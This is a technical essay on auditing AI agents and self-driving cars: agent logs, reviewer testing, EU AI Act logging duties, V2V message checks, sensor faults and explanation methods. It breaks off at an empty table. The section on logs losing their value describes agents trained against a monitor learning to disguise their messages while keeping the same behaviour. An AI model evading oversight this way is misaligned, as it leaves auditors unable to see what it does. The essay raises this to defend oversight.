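A full record of an agent's work can contain private conversations, addresses and business secrets. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting only a hash in the transparency log and keeping the content elsewhere with tighter access controls. A hash does not hide values that are easy to guess. If a record contains only a price in whole euros up to €1,000, anyone can hash all thousand possibilities and find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it and keeping that number secret, but the auditor will need the number to check the record against the hash.

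Correlation identifiers create another privacy problem, because they let companies link one person's activity across services. The draft suggests encrypting identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them, or replacing the list of earlier participants with a code when a task leaves an organisation. The second option makes the auditor depend on that organisation to translate the code, so a user who may need to dispute a booking has reason to prefer encrypted identifiers that an auditor chosen in advance can read.

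The cost of recording what agents read depends largely on how a company stores its logs. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and each step adds 8 kilobytes of text to what the model reads. Saving the model's entire input at every step takes about 10 megabytes, while saving each addition once takes 400 kilobytes. For 10,000 tasks a day over six months, the first method takes about 18 terabytes and the second about 720 gigabytes. Both let an auditor reconstruct what the model read at each step, so a company can use the smaller one, and cost is a poor argument against keeping the text.

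Some companies save money by keeping only a random sample of traces. This works for finding slow software but is poorly suited to investigating a particular failure. If three companies each keep a tenth of their traces, chosen independently, the chance that all three have kept the traces for a given task is one in a thousand. They could instead agree to keep traces for the same tasks, and for every task that involves payments or other actions that are hard to reverse.

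### Testing whether reviewers can use the logs

A more serious objection is that busy agents, like V2V radios, send more than a person can read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving. More logging could make this worse if it only gives reviewers more to read.

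Software can do most of the matching by comparing both entries for every step and sending people the mismatches, along with a random sample of tasks that look normal. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue grows beyond that limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers.

They also recommend that the company test reviewers by sampling finished workflows and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened. The company then measures how accurate the reconstructions were, how long they took, how many handovers the reviewers missed and how confident the reviewers were. In the flight example, a good reviewer would identify the handover between the agency and the airline. If a reviewer confidently blamed the user's agent instead, the logs,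 the display or the training would need work.

Such a test needs cases with known answers. A company can plant errors in test workflows, or have experts study real ones without time pressure and compare their findings with those of reviewers under a normal workload. If reviewers solve all of ten representative cases, their true failure rate could still be as high as about one in four, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They would have to solve about 60 without a mistake to bring that limit down to 5 per cent.

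The logs can also lose their value if developers use them to train the agents. If a monitor lowers an agent's score for suspicious messages, the agent may learn to write messages that the monitor does not flag while continuing to do the same thing. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers not to base training rewards on the monitor's scores or the content of messages between agents. Developers who follow this advice lose a convenient way to discourage bad behaviour, but for an auditor the benefit outweighs the loss, because a complete log of disguised messages would be of little use.

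### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

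These articles do not specify a shared correlation identifier, a separate identity for each agent, or protection against later changes to the logs. A company could therefore comply and still hold logs that an auditor cannot match to anyone else's.

The duties do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain systems for education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The paper adds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that books flights would probably fall outside the high-risk category, so a customer who wants usable logs from it should ask for them in the contract.

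## Checking the safety messages that vehicles broadcast

A person can compare agents' logs days after a booking goes wrong, but a radio warning sent to a car must be checked within a fraction of a second. Software can do this because vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages have a fixed format and describe physical motion, which follows known laws.

### What a message contains

The basic safety message has 14 required fields, according to Andrade Salazar, McDaniel and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Based Misbehavior Detection System for V2X Communications*.

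| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity and order | Temporary ID, message count (0 to 127), time within the current minute |
| Position | Latitude, longitude, elevation, estimated accuracy |
| Motion | Speed, heading, steering-wheel angle, acceleration (including how fast the car is turning), gear |
| Vehicle | State of the brakes, length and width |

Safety applications in cars within range (300 metres or more) use these fields, which are updated ten times a second, to calculate whether a collision is likely. One warns of hard braking if a car ahead in the same or an adjacent lane reports a deceleration of at least 3.92 m/s². Others cover blind spots, junctions and left turns.

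The designers of the American certificate system assumed that these programs would only alert a human driver. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a risk assessment based on this assumption. It found that hacking posed no direct threat to life, and that the main danger was drivers switching the system off after too many false warnings. That finding does not cover a car that, like the one in the dust storm, brakes by itself in response to a radio message.

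### Where cars use these radios

Two incompatible kinds of radio carry the messages. DSRC (dedicated short-range communications) is related to Wi-Fi, and C-V2X (cellular vehicle-to-everything) comes from mobile-phone technology. The US radio regulator, the FCC, is ending DSRC operations on 14 December 2026 and registers new roadside units only if they use C-V2X. The vehicle radio service keeps the upper 30 megahertz of the 5.9 GHz band, according to Fitzgerald and Harper's *US FCC adopts new ITS rules to govern C-V2X deployment*. If an older American car stops sending messages after DSRC operations end, the cause may be the rule rather than a fault.

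American vehicle rules don't require radios for broadcasting safety messages, because NHTSA's 2017 proposal to require them never took effect. Europe once supported only DSRC but now leaves the choice of technology open, according to *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？* (范, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper. India plans to require C-V2X in all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, from October 2028. A Chinese draft standard would require it in new commercial buses and lorries 25 months after taking effect.

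In the first half of 2026, about 4 per cent of new passenger cars in China (344,000) had C-V2X fitted at the factory. If 4 per cent of all cars on the road had it, both cars would have it in only about one in 600 chance encounters. An auditor therefore cannot treat a car's receiving no messages as evidence that no other car was nearby.

### Checking the signature

Each car holds secret keys and matching certificates issued by an authority that receivers trust. The car uses a key to calculate a signature from the contents of each message. The receiver checks the signature against the certificate, then checks that the authority issued the certificate and has not revoked it. If anyone changes a digit of the message in transit, the signature no longer matches.

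A "signature valid" entry in a log therefore proves to an auditor that the holder of a certified key sent exactly this message, but not that the message is true. A car with a faulty satellite receiver will still sign the wrong position. Andrade Salazar and colleagues add that an attacker can tamper with a car's sensors or internal network, and the car will then sign the false values with a genuine key.

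### Checking that a message is physically possible

The receiver can next apply a plausibility check, which tests whether a message agrees with physics, earlier messages and the receiver's own sensors. The simplest version uses only one message. No ordinary car travels at 150 m/s or brakes at 30 m/s², so software can flag such values. This works because every field has a known physical meaning, unlike the learned features that some experimental cars exchange.

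The receiver can also use the radio signal to check a sender's claimed position. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes two tests. A message fails the first if the claimed position is beyond the radio's range plus a margin. In the second, the receiver uses the signal to estimate the sender's distance, and rejects the message if the claimed distance differs from that estimate by more than a set fraction of it. For example, if the fraction is 30 per cent and the receiver estimates 40 metres, the claimed distance can differ by at most 12 metres, so a message claiming 100 metres fails.

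Signal-based estimates are noisy, so honest messages sometimes fail the tests. The designers tried lowering a sender's trust score after each failure, but this reduced the scores of honest cars, so they settled for dropping the message. An auditor should likewise treat a rejected message as a reason to investigate, not as proof of an attack. The tests also don't work on forwarded messages, because the receiver never picked up the original sender's signal.

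### Comparing a message with earlier ones

Suppose a car reports a speed of 20 m/s, but its reported position changes by 6 metres between two messages sent 0.1 seconds apart. That change implies a speed of 6 / 0.1 = 60 m/s. At least one of the fields in the messages is wrong, although the comparison cannot show which.

The receiver has to use the actual time between the messages it compares. If it lost the two messages in between, the positions are 0.3 seconds apart and the implied speed is 6 / 0.3 = 20 m/s, which matches the claimed speed. The receiver can detect such gaps from the message count and time fields, so an auditor needs both in the log to repeat the check.

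Measurement errors also limit how strict the check can be. Satellite positions have errors of a metre or more that vary over time, according to *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026). If each position has an independent random error of about 1 metre, the difference between two positions has an error of about 1.4 metres, which produces an error of about 14 m/s in a speed calculated over 0.1 seconds. A receiver that flagged every discrepancy above 10 m/s would then flag about half of all genuine messages. Over a full second, the speed error falls to about 1.4 m/s, and the same threshold would almost never flag a genuine message. In practice, consecutive satellite errors are usually similar and partly cancel out, so short intervals work better than this calculation suggests. A longer interval is still more reliable, but it leaves a false message unchallenged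 for longer.

Andrade Salazar and colleagues built a detector that makes several comparisons of this kind. It uses five equations of motion to calculate one field from others and flags the message if the calculated and reported values differ by more than a set threshold. The detector is likely to catch an attacker who changes only the speed, because the position and acceleration still describe the real motion. But an attacker can keep the fields consistent by changing them all together.

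### Comparing a message with the receiver's own sensors

Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that reports a position 3 metres to the left of its true one. On a road with right-hand traffic, the reported position is in the oncoming lane. The table shows two messages from such a car, as an oncoming car would receive them. The second coordinate is the distance from the centre of the receiver's lane.

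| Time | True position | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 80 m along, 3 m across | 80 m along, 0 m across |
| 0.1 s | 78 m along, 3 m across | 78 m along, 0 m across |

The reported position moves 2 metres in 0.1 seconds, which matches the car's claimed speed of 20 m/s, and the claimed heading and acceleration match too. A constant offset in position disappears when the receiver subtracts one position from another, so no comparison between this sender's messages can expose it. The signature is valid and every value is possible for a real car, but the messages describe a head-on collision course.

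The receiving car's lidar or radar can expose the false position by showing that the oncoming car is 3 metres to the side, in its own lane. This measurement has to be independent of the message. If the car merges the radio position with its sensor data before comparing them, the false position may distort the result.

Even honest messages can lead to errors when a car merges them with its own sensor data. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) reports that satellite errors alone can create "ghost vehicles", which appear when the software fails to recognise that a radio position and a sensor detection belong to the same car. In one simulated setting, a car had an average of four ghosts around it. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) finds that receiving more messages with errors can also make the positions of correctly matched cars less accurate. An auditor who finds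 a nonexistent car in the merged data should therefore check satellite accuracy before suspecting an attacker.

Sensors also cannot check messages about places they cannot reach. If a message reports a car behind a building, the receiving vehicle's radar will detect nothing there, whether the car is real or an attacker invented it. Radio warnings are most valuable in these places. The two-stage brake described earlier is one way to act on a warning that the sensors cannot confirm.

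Another car or a roadside camera may have a clear view of the hazard, but the receiver has to know that the reports come from separate sources. Under the American design, each car has at least 20 valid certificates at once, so one compromised car could pose as 20 cars that all confirm the same invented hazard. *SECMACE* (2017), a proposal for a different certificate system, prevents this by giving each car certificates whose lifetimes do not overlap.

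### Pseudonyms and who can link them

A car that signed every message with the same certificate would be easy to follow around a city. The American system therefore issues pseudonym certificates, which contain no name or number plate. Each is valid for a week, and a car switches between 20 or more of them, for example every five minutes. Brecht and colleagues considered certificates valid for five minutes, but a car would need 105,120 a year, and over 95 per cent would go unused because most cars are parked most of the time.

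The system divides the information needed to identify a car among separate organisations.

| Organisation | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Which car requested certificates | The contents of the certificates |
| Pseudonym certificate authority | The contents of each certificate | Which car received it |
| Two linkage authorities | One half each of the numbers that connect a car's certificates | The other half |
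| Misbehaviour authority | The messages that other cars reported | Which certificates belong to the same car, unless the others help |

At least two organisations have to cooperate to track a car. Europe also separates the authority that enrols a car from the one that issues its pseudonyms, according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022).

Pseudonyms only modestly hinder an audit of a single crash. Suppose the oncoming car in the dust storm changed its certificate during the episode. An auditor would see one sender disappear from the log and another appear two metres further on at the same speed, and could safely treat them as the same car. Brecht and colleagues accept that anyone who records all of a car's messages can follow it in this way.

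The auditor would struggle to tell whether the same car had been sending wrong positions for weeks, because its messages from other days carry unrelated certificates. The message also does not show whose car sent it, so the auditor does not know whom to ask for the other log. The linking procedure that Brecht and colleagues describe exists to investigate misbehaviour. Investigators of ordinary crashes would need a legal right to use it, or a sender who comes forward.

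### Reporting and revoking a sender

A car that detects suspicious messages can put them in an encrypted report, together with the sender's certificates and its own signature. The registration authority shuffles reports from many cars before passing them on, so that the misbehaviour authority cannot trace the reporters' routes. The investigation then proceeds as follows:

1. The misbehaviour authority picks out suspicious certificates and asks the pseudonym certificate authority for the encrypted linkage numbers behind them.
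2. It asks one linkage authority whether two of these numbers belong to the same car. The answer can be a plain yes or no.
3. If it decides to revoke the car, the registration authority refuses the car new certificates, without revealing its long-term identity.
4. Both linkage authorities release a secret number called a seed, and the misbehaviour authority publishes the two seeds on a revocation list.

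Any receiver can use the two seeds to calculate which certificates the car will use from then on. One entry of about 40 bytes therefore replaces up to 3,120 certificates, a three-year supply. The calculation works only forwards in time. This keeps the driver's earlier journeys private, but it also prevents an auditor from using the list to collect messages that the car sent before its revocation.

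Revocation takes time to reach other cars. Brecht and colleagues cite a simulation in which a revocation list sent from one roadside unit spread from car to car across the Zurich area within a few hours. Until a receiver has the new list, it keeps accepting the revoked car's signatures. An auditor therefore needs to know which version of the list the receiver held when the message arrived, not only whether the sender had been revoked by the time of the audit.

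Cars also have limited storage. The design assumes that every car can store at least 10,000 entries, and the full system would serve 300 million vehicles. If more than one vehicle in 30,000 were revoked, some cars would have to keep some entries and discard others.

5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022) limits "misbehaviour" to incorrect content in messages and in misbehaviour reports. Jamming the radio channel does not count, so a car with no misbehaviour reports may still have disrupted its neighbours. The definition rightly includes false reports, because an attacker could use them to get an honest car revoked. Brecht and colleagues recommend that the certificate and linkage authorities log every request from the misbehaviour authority and that those logs be audited regularly.

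### How well detectors perform

Researchers usually test detectors on simulated traffic because field trials are expensive. The newest large dataset is Hermann, Remmers and colleagues' *VeReMi NextGen* (2026), which simulates traffic on city streets and motorways around Ingolstadt, Germany. It includes sensor errors and pseudonym changes, and one vehicle in five is an attacker. The 15 attack types range from constant position offsets to false reports of braking.

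In *Communication-aware dynamic graph learning for V2X misbehavior detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained software on a selection of this data to sort ten-second stretches of traffic into four classes: normal, position offset, speed offset and replay of old data. It classified 96.4 per cent correctly. A simpler version that used only statistics about position, speed and other physical quantities scored about 0.6 percentage points lower, so most of the accuracy came from those quantities. The software identifies the type of attack but not the attacking car, so it is more useful for choosing which recordings to examine than for deciding whose credentials to revoke.

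Accuracy does not reveal the rate of false alarms. If the four classes were equally common in the test, the 3.6 per cent of errors could mean that the software flagged no normal traffic, or as much as 14 per cent of it. The difference matters greatly on real roads, where attackers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 96 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 4 per cent of honest cars:

| Share of attackers | Cars checked | Attackers flagged | Honest cars flagged | Alarms that are correct |
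|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1,000 | 192 | 32 | 86 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 96 | 39,996 | 0.24 per cent |

The same detector's alarms go from mostly correct to false more than 99 per cent of the time. Automatic revocation after a single alarm would remove about 400 honest cars for every attacker.

Incomplete data makes detection harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) deleted up to 20 per cent of the values in an older VeReMi dataset. With 20 per cent missing, their detector classified 82 per cent of cases correctly when the attackers broadcast a fixed false position, and 92 per cent when they broadcast random ones. It handled accidental gaps better than a standard method did, but attackers could often evade it by filling those gaps with carefully chosen false values.

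### From simulations to roads

Andrade Salazar and colleagues came closer to road conditions by using 22.5 million messages from four field trials. The messages contained real sensor errors, but the attacks were simulated. Their detector found about 85 to 95 per cent of the attacks, which is good evidence that comparisons between message fields still work with real equipment. However, real attackers may adapt once they know how a detector works.

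A high score can also come from quirks of the test data. *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems* found that detectors for a car's internal network often learned shortcuts specific to a dataset. VeReMi NextGen reduces a similar risk for V2V detectors by using separate areas of the map for training and testing, but it omits signal strength, so it can't be used to test the distance check described above.

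An operator can measure false alarms by running the detector on recorded traffic from ordinary cars, investigating a sample of the alarms and counting how many had innocent causes. To measure missed attacks, it can insert false messages into the same recordings. An auditor should ask for both results from the region where the cars will drive, since tall buildings and tunnels affect satellite positioning errors.

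Recordings still cannot show how traffic reacts to a false message. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulates those reactions with 1,870 vehicles and 76 kinds of attack. In one sequence, a car changed its speed because of a false message and then truthfully broadcast its new motion, which influenced a second car. The simulation cannot predict how often such attacks would cause crashes, because the normal check for a safe following speed was off while a car was carrying out a command triggered by a message. But it does show that a false message can affect a car that never received it. The second car's log would contain only true messages, so an auditor would need the first car's log to find the false one.

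## Testing what a sensor reported and what the model used

Comparing a radio message with lidar or radar can expose a false position, but only if the lidar or radar is right. Calibration records and other sensors help an auditor check that. Even if the measurement was correct, the driving software may have reacted to something else in the same data. To find out what in the measurement affected the decision, the auditor has to rerun the software on altered inputs.

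### How lidar and radar go wrong

Fog removes real points from a lidar's point cloud and adds false ones. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated dataset of driving in fog, calculates the loss of light with the Beer–Lambert law. The fraction of light that remains after travelling to an object and back is exp(−2*αR*), where *R* is the distance to the object and *α* is how strongly the fog weakens light per metre. In fog with a visibility of about 100 metres, *α* is about 0.03, so about 55 per cent of the light remains after a round trip to an object 10 metres away, but only 5 per cent for an object 50 metres away.

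Fog droplets near the car also send back echoes. Typical lidars output only the two or three strongest echoes in each direction, according to *Fog-FWL* (2026), so a person's echo can be missing from the data if the fog's echoes were stronger.

Software that cleans point clouds often deletes isolated points as noise. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) notes that this works badly in rain and fog, where false points form dense curtains, so each has many neighbours. The same rule could delete a distant pedestrian, who returns only a few scattered points.

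Reflective surfaces create a different error. A mirror-like panel deflects the laser pulse onto another object, but the lidar calculates positions as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it records an object behind the panel where none exists. Somebody could place such a panel on purpose. *MirrorGuard* (2026) tests software that deletes these phantom objects. On nine real recordings, the software began deleting them within one scan of their appearance. Such a filter can also delete real objects by mistake, so a log should include the deleted points.

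Radar has a similar weakness because its waves can bounce off a crash barrier or wall and produce a "ghost" in the wrong place, according to Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. They also report that dark surfaces can absorb a lidar's light and that pulses from other cars' lidars can add false points.

Even in clear air, an object returns fewer points the farther away it is. The gap between neighbouring laser beams is *r* tan *θ*, where *r* is the distance and *θ* the angle between the beams (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022, *OccAM's Laser*). If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, the gap is 3.5 cm at 10 metres and 17.5 cm at 50 metres. A person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide would return about 700 points at 10 metres and 28 at 50 metres.

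A stored point also usually doesn't include a measure of how reliable it is. *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* (2025) notes that conventional software discards the uncertainty in the raw measurement when it creates the points, and proposes storing a probability with each one. Without that probability, an auditor cannot tell a point based on a strong echo from one that barely crossed the detection threshold.

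### Calibration records

Software needs each sensor's position and orientation to place objects correctly. If a knock turns a lidar by one degree, an object 10 metres ahead appears 17 cm to one side, and one 50 metres ahead appears 87 cm off. That could make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the lane. Heat and vibration can cause the same kind of drift more slowly. The point cloud still looks normal after a calibration fault because, unlike in fog, it stays sharp and complete.

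The auditor should ask when the sensor was last calibrated, by what method, how much error remained, and what repairs or collisions followed. Recorded drives provide a further check, because a signpost should appear in the same place in the lidar, the camera and a map. The pattern of any mismatch suggests its cause:

- If it grows in proportion to distance, a sensor has probably turned.
- If it grows with the car's speed, the sensors' clocks probably disagree. At 50 km/h, an error of 50 milliseconds shifts an object by 70 cm.
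- If it stays constant, the software probably has the wrong mounting position.

Good overall performance is weak evidence that every sensor works. Possenti and colleagues note that software which combines sensors can compensate for a degraded one without identifying it. They published 94 routines that add known faults to recordings at four levels of severity, including 27 routines for lidar and 26 for radar. An auditor could run the altered recordings through a car's diagnostic software and count how many it flags. The routines imitate the symptoms of a fault rather than its physical cause, so a good score would not guarantee that the software detects real faults equally well.

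### When two sensors fail together

Suppose a lidar and a camera each miss an object once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million cases (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if half of each sensor's failures occur in fog that disables both, they fail together about once in 2,000 cases, which is 500 times as often.

If a shared cause accounts for just 1 per cent of each sensor's failures, both sensors fail together about once in 91,000 cases, 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. An auditor therefore needs to know the conditions in which each sensor fails, as well as how often.

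Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded drives, which contained 187,544 labelled objects. The last column of the table is the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both detectors would miss the same object if their failures were independent.

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
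|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The test counted an object as missed if the detector's box overlapped the true one by less than 30 per cent, even if the detector had found the object but misplaced it. These rates therefore do not show how often a car overlooks a person in front of it. At every distance, the two detectors missed the same objects more often than they would have if their misses were independent, and within 10 metres they did so nearly 80 per cent more often, so distance is not the only shared cause. Other objects blocking the view probably account for some of the rest. The data do not include the light or weather for each object, so they cannot show how much fog contributes.

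A second sensor is a more useful check if it fails for different reasons than the first. *FogDrive* reports that fog weakens both cameras and lidars but barely affects radar, because radar waves are about 4 mm long, at least 100 times the width of a fog droplet. Radar is therefore a better check on lidar in fog than a camera is. Lidar's false echoes from fog and radar's ghost objects have unrelated causes and would rarely coincide, so an object that appears in both radar and lidar is probably real. A second lidar of the same model would share most of the first one's weaknesses, much as ice can block several identical airspeed sensors on an aircraft at once.

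When two sensors disagree, the auditor should consider the type of object. In the test by Cao and colleagues, 16.8 per cent of traffic cones were detected by the camera alone, compared with 2.9 per cent of trucks. A lidar detector's failure to find a cone is therefore weaker evidence that none was there than its failure to find a truck.

### From points to objects

The brightness stored with each lidar point is a poor guide to what the object is, because it varies with material, distance and angle, according to *Enhancing LiDAR Point Features with Foundation Model Priors for 3D Object Detection* (2025). Detection software commonly works in five steps:

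1. It divides space into small cubes, called voxels, or into vertical columns, and groups the points in each.
2. A neural network converts each group into a list of numbers, called features, and combines them with those of neighbouring groups.
3. It flattens the result into a map of features seen from above. Some newer designs skip this step, including *SparseVoxFormer* (2025).
4. It proposes boxes where objects might be, then adjusts their position and size.
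5. It gives each box a label and a confidence score, and discards boxes that score below a threshold.

The system can lose a person at any of these steps. Voxels 20 cm wide give the network little information about a person who returned only 28 points, and a confidence threshold of 0.3 removes a box that scored 0.29. Labeling can also fail, as in the Tempe crash, where the software detected the pedestrian but kept changing its classification of her.

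### Explaining a detection

The simplest explanation is a picture of the points, coloured by height or brightness, with the detector's boxes drawn in. A viewer can quickly spot a missed pedestrian or a box around empty road. However, people are good at recognising a human figure in a few dots, so the viewer may assume that the detector recognised it for the same reasons.

Another method scores each point by its influence on the output. The auditor calculates the gradient, which measures how much the output *f* would change if an input value *x* changed slightly, and multiplies it by *x*: influence = *x* × ∂*f*/∂*x*. This requires access to the model's internals and fails for detectors whose early steps, such as some ways of grouping points, have no usable gradient.

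Gradient scores can also reflect the scene more than the model. *Kinematic Causal Attribution* (Wang, 2026) compared explanation methods on models that classify people's actions, such as a wave or a kick, in depth-camera clips. When Wang replaced all of one model's trained weights with random numbers, its gradient scores still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals. The random model had learned nothing, so most of the pattern must have come from the clips. An auditor can run this check on any explanation method if the developer supplies a randomised copy of the model.

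A third approach is to delete points and rerun the detector, which needs no access to the model's internals. Schinagl and colleagues delete random groups of voxels many times. They score each run by how closely the new detection matches the original one, giving zero if the label changes or the boxes no longer overlap. The importance of a point is its average score over the runs that kept it:

importance of point *j* = (sum of scores in runs that kept *j*) / (number of runs that kept *j*)

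The method keeps a larger share of distant voxels, because a far-off object has few to lose.

Deletion tends to fail when the evidence is redundant. If a pedestrian's legs or torso alone would be enough for a detection, deleting either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Wang found that deleting body regions one at a time worked worse when the regions were small, and that deleting random combinations largely solved the problem. The choice of regions also affects whether a person can understand the result. *InfoCons* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for groups of points that both influence the prediction and form a recognisable part of the object.

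Some methods move points instead of deleting them. One older method moves them to the centre of an object, on the assumption that the centre contains no information. Schinagl and colleagues object that a real lidar can detect a driver through a car's side window, so points inside the car may matter.

Wang's method separates two possible reasons for a decision, an object's shape and its motion. One edit freezes a body part in place but keeps its shape, and another replaces it with a shapeless dot that follows the same path. A third edit removes both shape and motion by leaving the dot still. The importance of motion is the average of its effect with and without the shape:

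motion = ½ [(original − frozen) + (moving dot − still dot)]

Here each term is the model's score for its original answer.

The auditor can also search for a change to the input that would produce a different action. For a robot with input *x*, this means finding the smallest change to *x* that brings the output *f*(*x*) within a chosen range. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (Remman and Lekkas, 2025) describes a search for what would make a small wheeled robot, which receives 180 lidar distances, reverse instead of driving forward. A general-purpose search altered each distance separately and produced a noisy scan that no real room would create. Remman and Lekkas's own search placed imaginary round and rectangular obstacles and calculated the distances from them, which gave a realistic scene. They then tested some of their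 results on the real robot using cardboard boxes. This kind of search finds one change that would be enough to alter the action, but that change may not involve whatever caused the original action.

### Probing for human concepts

An auditor may want to know whether a model represents a concept that people use, such as "person partly hidden by a car". *FastCAV* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The auditor collects examples of the concept and random examples, runs both through the model, and records the activations at one layer. The auditor then trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. If it separates them well, the layer contains information about the concept, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary represents it.

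A model can contain information without using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) studied a driving planner with a single camera. Internal features revealed the intended route with 98.3 per cent accuracy. However, some features that responded when researchers edited the image had little effect on braking when the researchers changed those features directly. To test whether a model uses a concept, an auditor should therefore shift the model's activations along the direction that represents the concept and check whether the action changes.

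A probe also finds only concepts that somebody thought to test for. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models could infer patients' recorded race from X-rays. Doctors cannot do this by looking at the images, so a radiologist listing concepts to probe for might well have left race out.

That finding alone does not show that a diagnostic model uses race. According to a later review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, such models may be less accurate for racial groups that are underrepresented in the training data. A gap in accuracy could therefore appear even if the model does not use race. Testing whether it does would again require changing the information about race inside the model and rerunning the diagnosis.

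### Testing an explanation

A good explanation should predict what the system does when the named cause is removed. "The car braked fully because its lidar detected a pedestrian" makes such a prediction about the dust-storm car. An auditor could test it as follows:

1. Write down the prediction before the rerun. Without the pedestrian's points, the car should continue braking gently because of the radio warning, but should not brake fully.
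2. Remove the pedestrian's points and fill the gap with the road and dust that the body was blocking. Otherwise the detector might respond to a person-shaped hole.
3. Replay the recording through the same software version, several times if its output varies.
4. Run a matched control that removes an equal number of dust points from elsewhere. The car should still brake fully.

If the car brakes fully without the pedestrian's points, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If it does not brake fully in the control, the software may be sensitive to any missing points, and the result is little evidence of how the pedestrian affected braking.

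To test an explanation that ranks points by importance, researchers use a deletion curve, which tracks how quickly the detection weakens as they delete points from most to least important. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) gives a score for object detectors that multiplies the overlap between the new and old boxes by the new confidence, then divides by the old confidence. If the ranking is good, this score should fall quickly. For example, if the boxes overlap by half and confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the score is 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.25.

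Wang used a simpler version that tracks only the model's confidence in its original answer. The table shows average confidence throughout the deletion process for 287 clips, so a lower number means a better ranking.

| Order in which points were deleted | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.916 |
| Random-deletion method of Schinagl and colleagues | 0.853 |
| Simple gradient score | 0.655 |
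| Attention weights (how strongly the model's last layer draws on each part of the input) | 0.542 |
| Effect of deleting one body region at a time | 0.233 |
| Wang's method, with random combinations of regions | 0.179 |

The random-deletion method did little better than chance because the models could still recognise an action after losing many scattered points. Schinagl and colleagues designed it for road lidar, where a distant pedestrian shows up as only a few points, so it may work better there.

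Deletion scores can mislead when an auditor compares different groups of detections. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) found correlations of 0.70 to 0.82 between these scores and the detector's original confidence. Explanations for pedestrians at night could look better or worse than those for pedestrians by day just because the detector was less confident at night. The auditor should compare detections of similar confidence.

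The most convincing tests use a model whose correct explanation is known in advance. Wang created two classification tasks from clips of people moving their right arm. In the first, some clips showed the arm moving at quarter speed, so the two classes differed only in the arm's motion. In the second, some clips showed the arm three times as thick, so the classes differed only in its shape. Wang then trained three types of model on each task and measured how much of the arm's importance the explanation method attributed to motion.

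| Type of model | Trained on motion | Trained on shape |
|---|---|---|
| P4Transformer | 83% | 60% |
| PSTNet | 86% | 30% |
| Mamba4D | 92% | 61% |

The share was higher for the motion task each time, as it should be. However, a reading of 60 per cent could come from a model that needed only shape. Freezing an arm also changes its pose in later frames, which may explain part of this. The method is therefore better for comparing two models than for judging one alone. The P4Transformer learned the motion task in only three of six training runs.

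### Driving models that state their reasons

Some newer driving models take in camera images, write a reason such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then output a path. An auditor can read the reason, but it may not have determined the path. In some designs, the model produces both the text and the path from the same visual features, and the path does not depend on the text, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field.

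Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models by editing their stated reasons while leaving the images alone. Even a harmless change of wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect = distance(path after edit, original path) − distance(path after paraphrase, original path)

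The distance is an average over all points of the path. The table shows the effect of deleting the text and of changing its decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the camera images. ORION's figures come from 799 scenes, and the others from a separate set of 349.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Images blanked |
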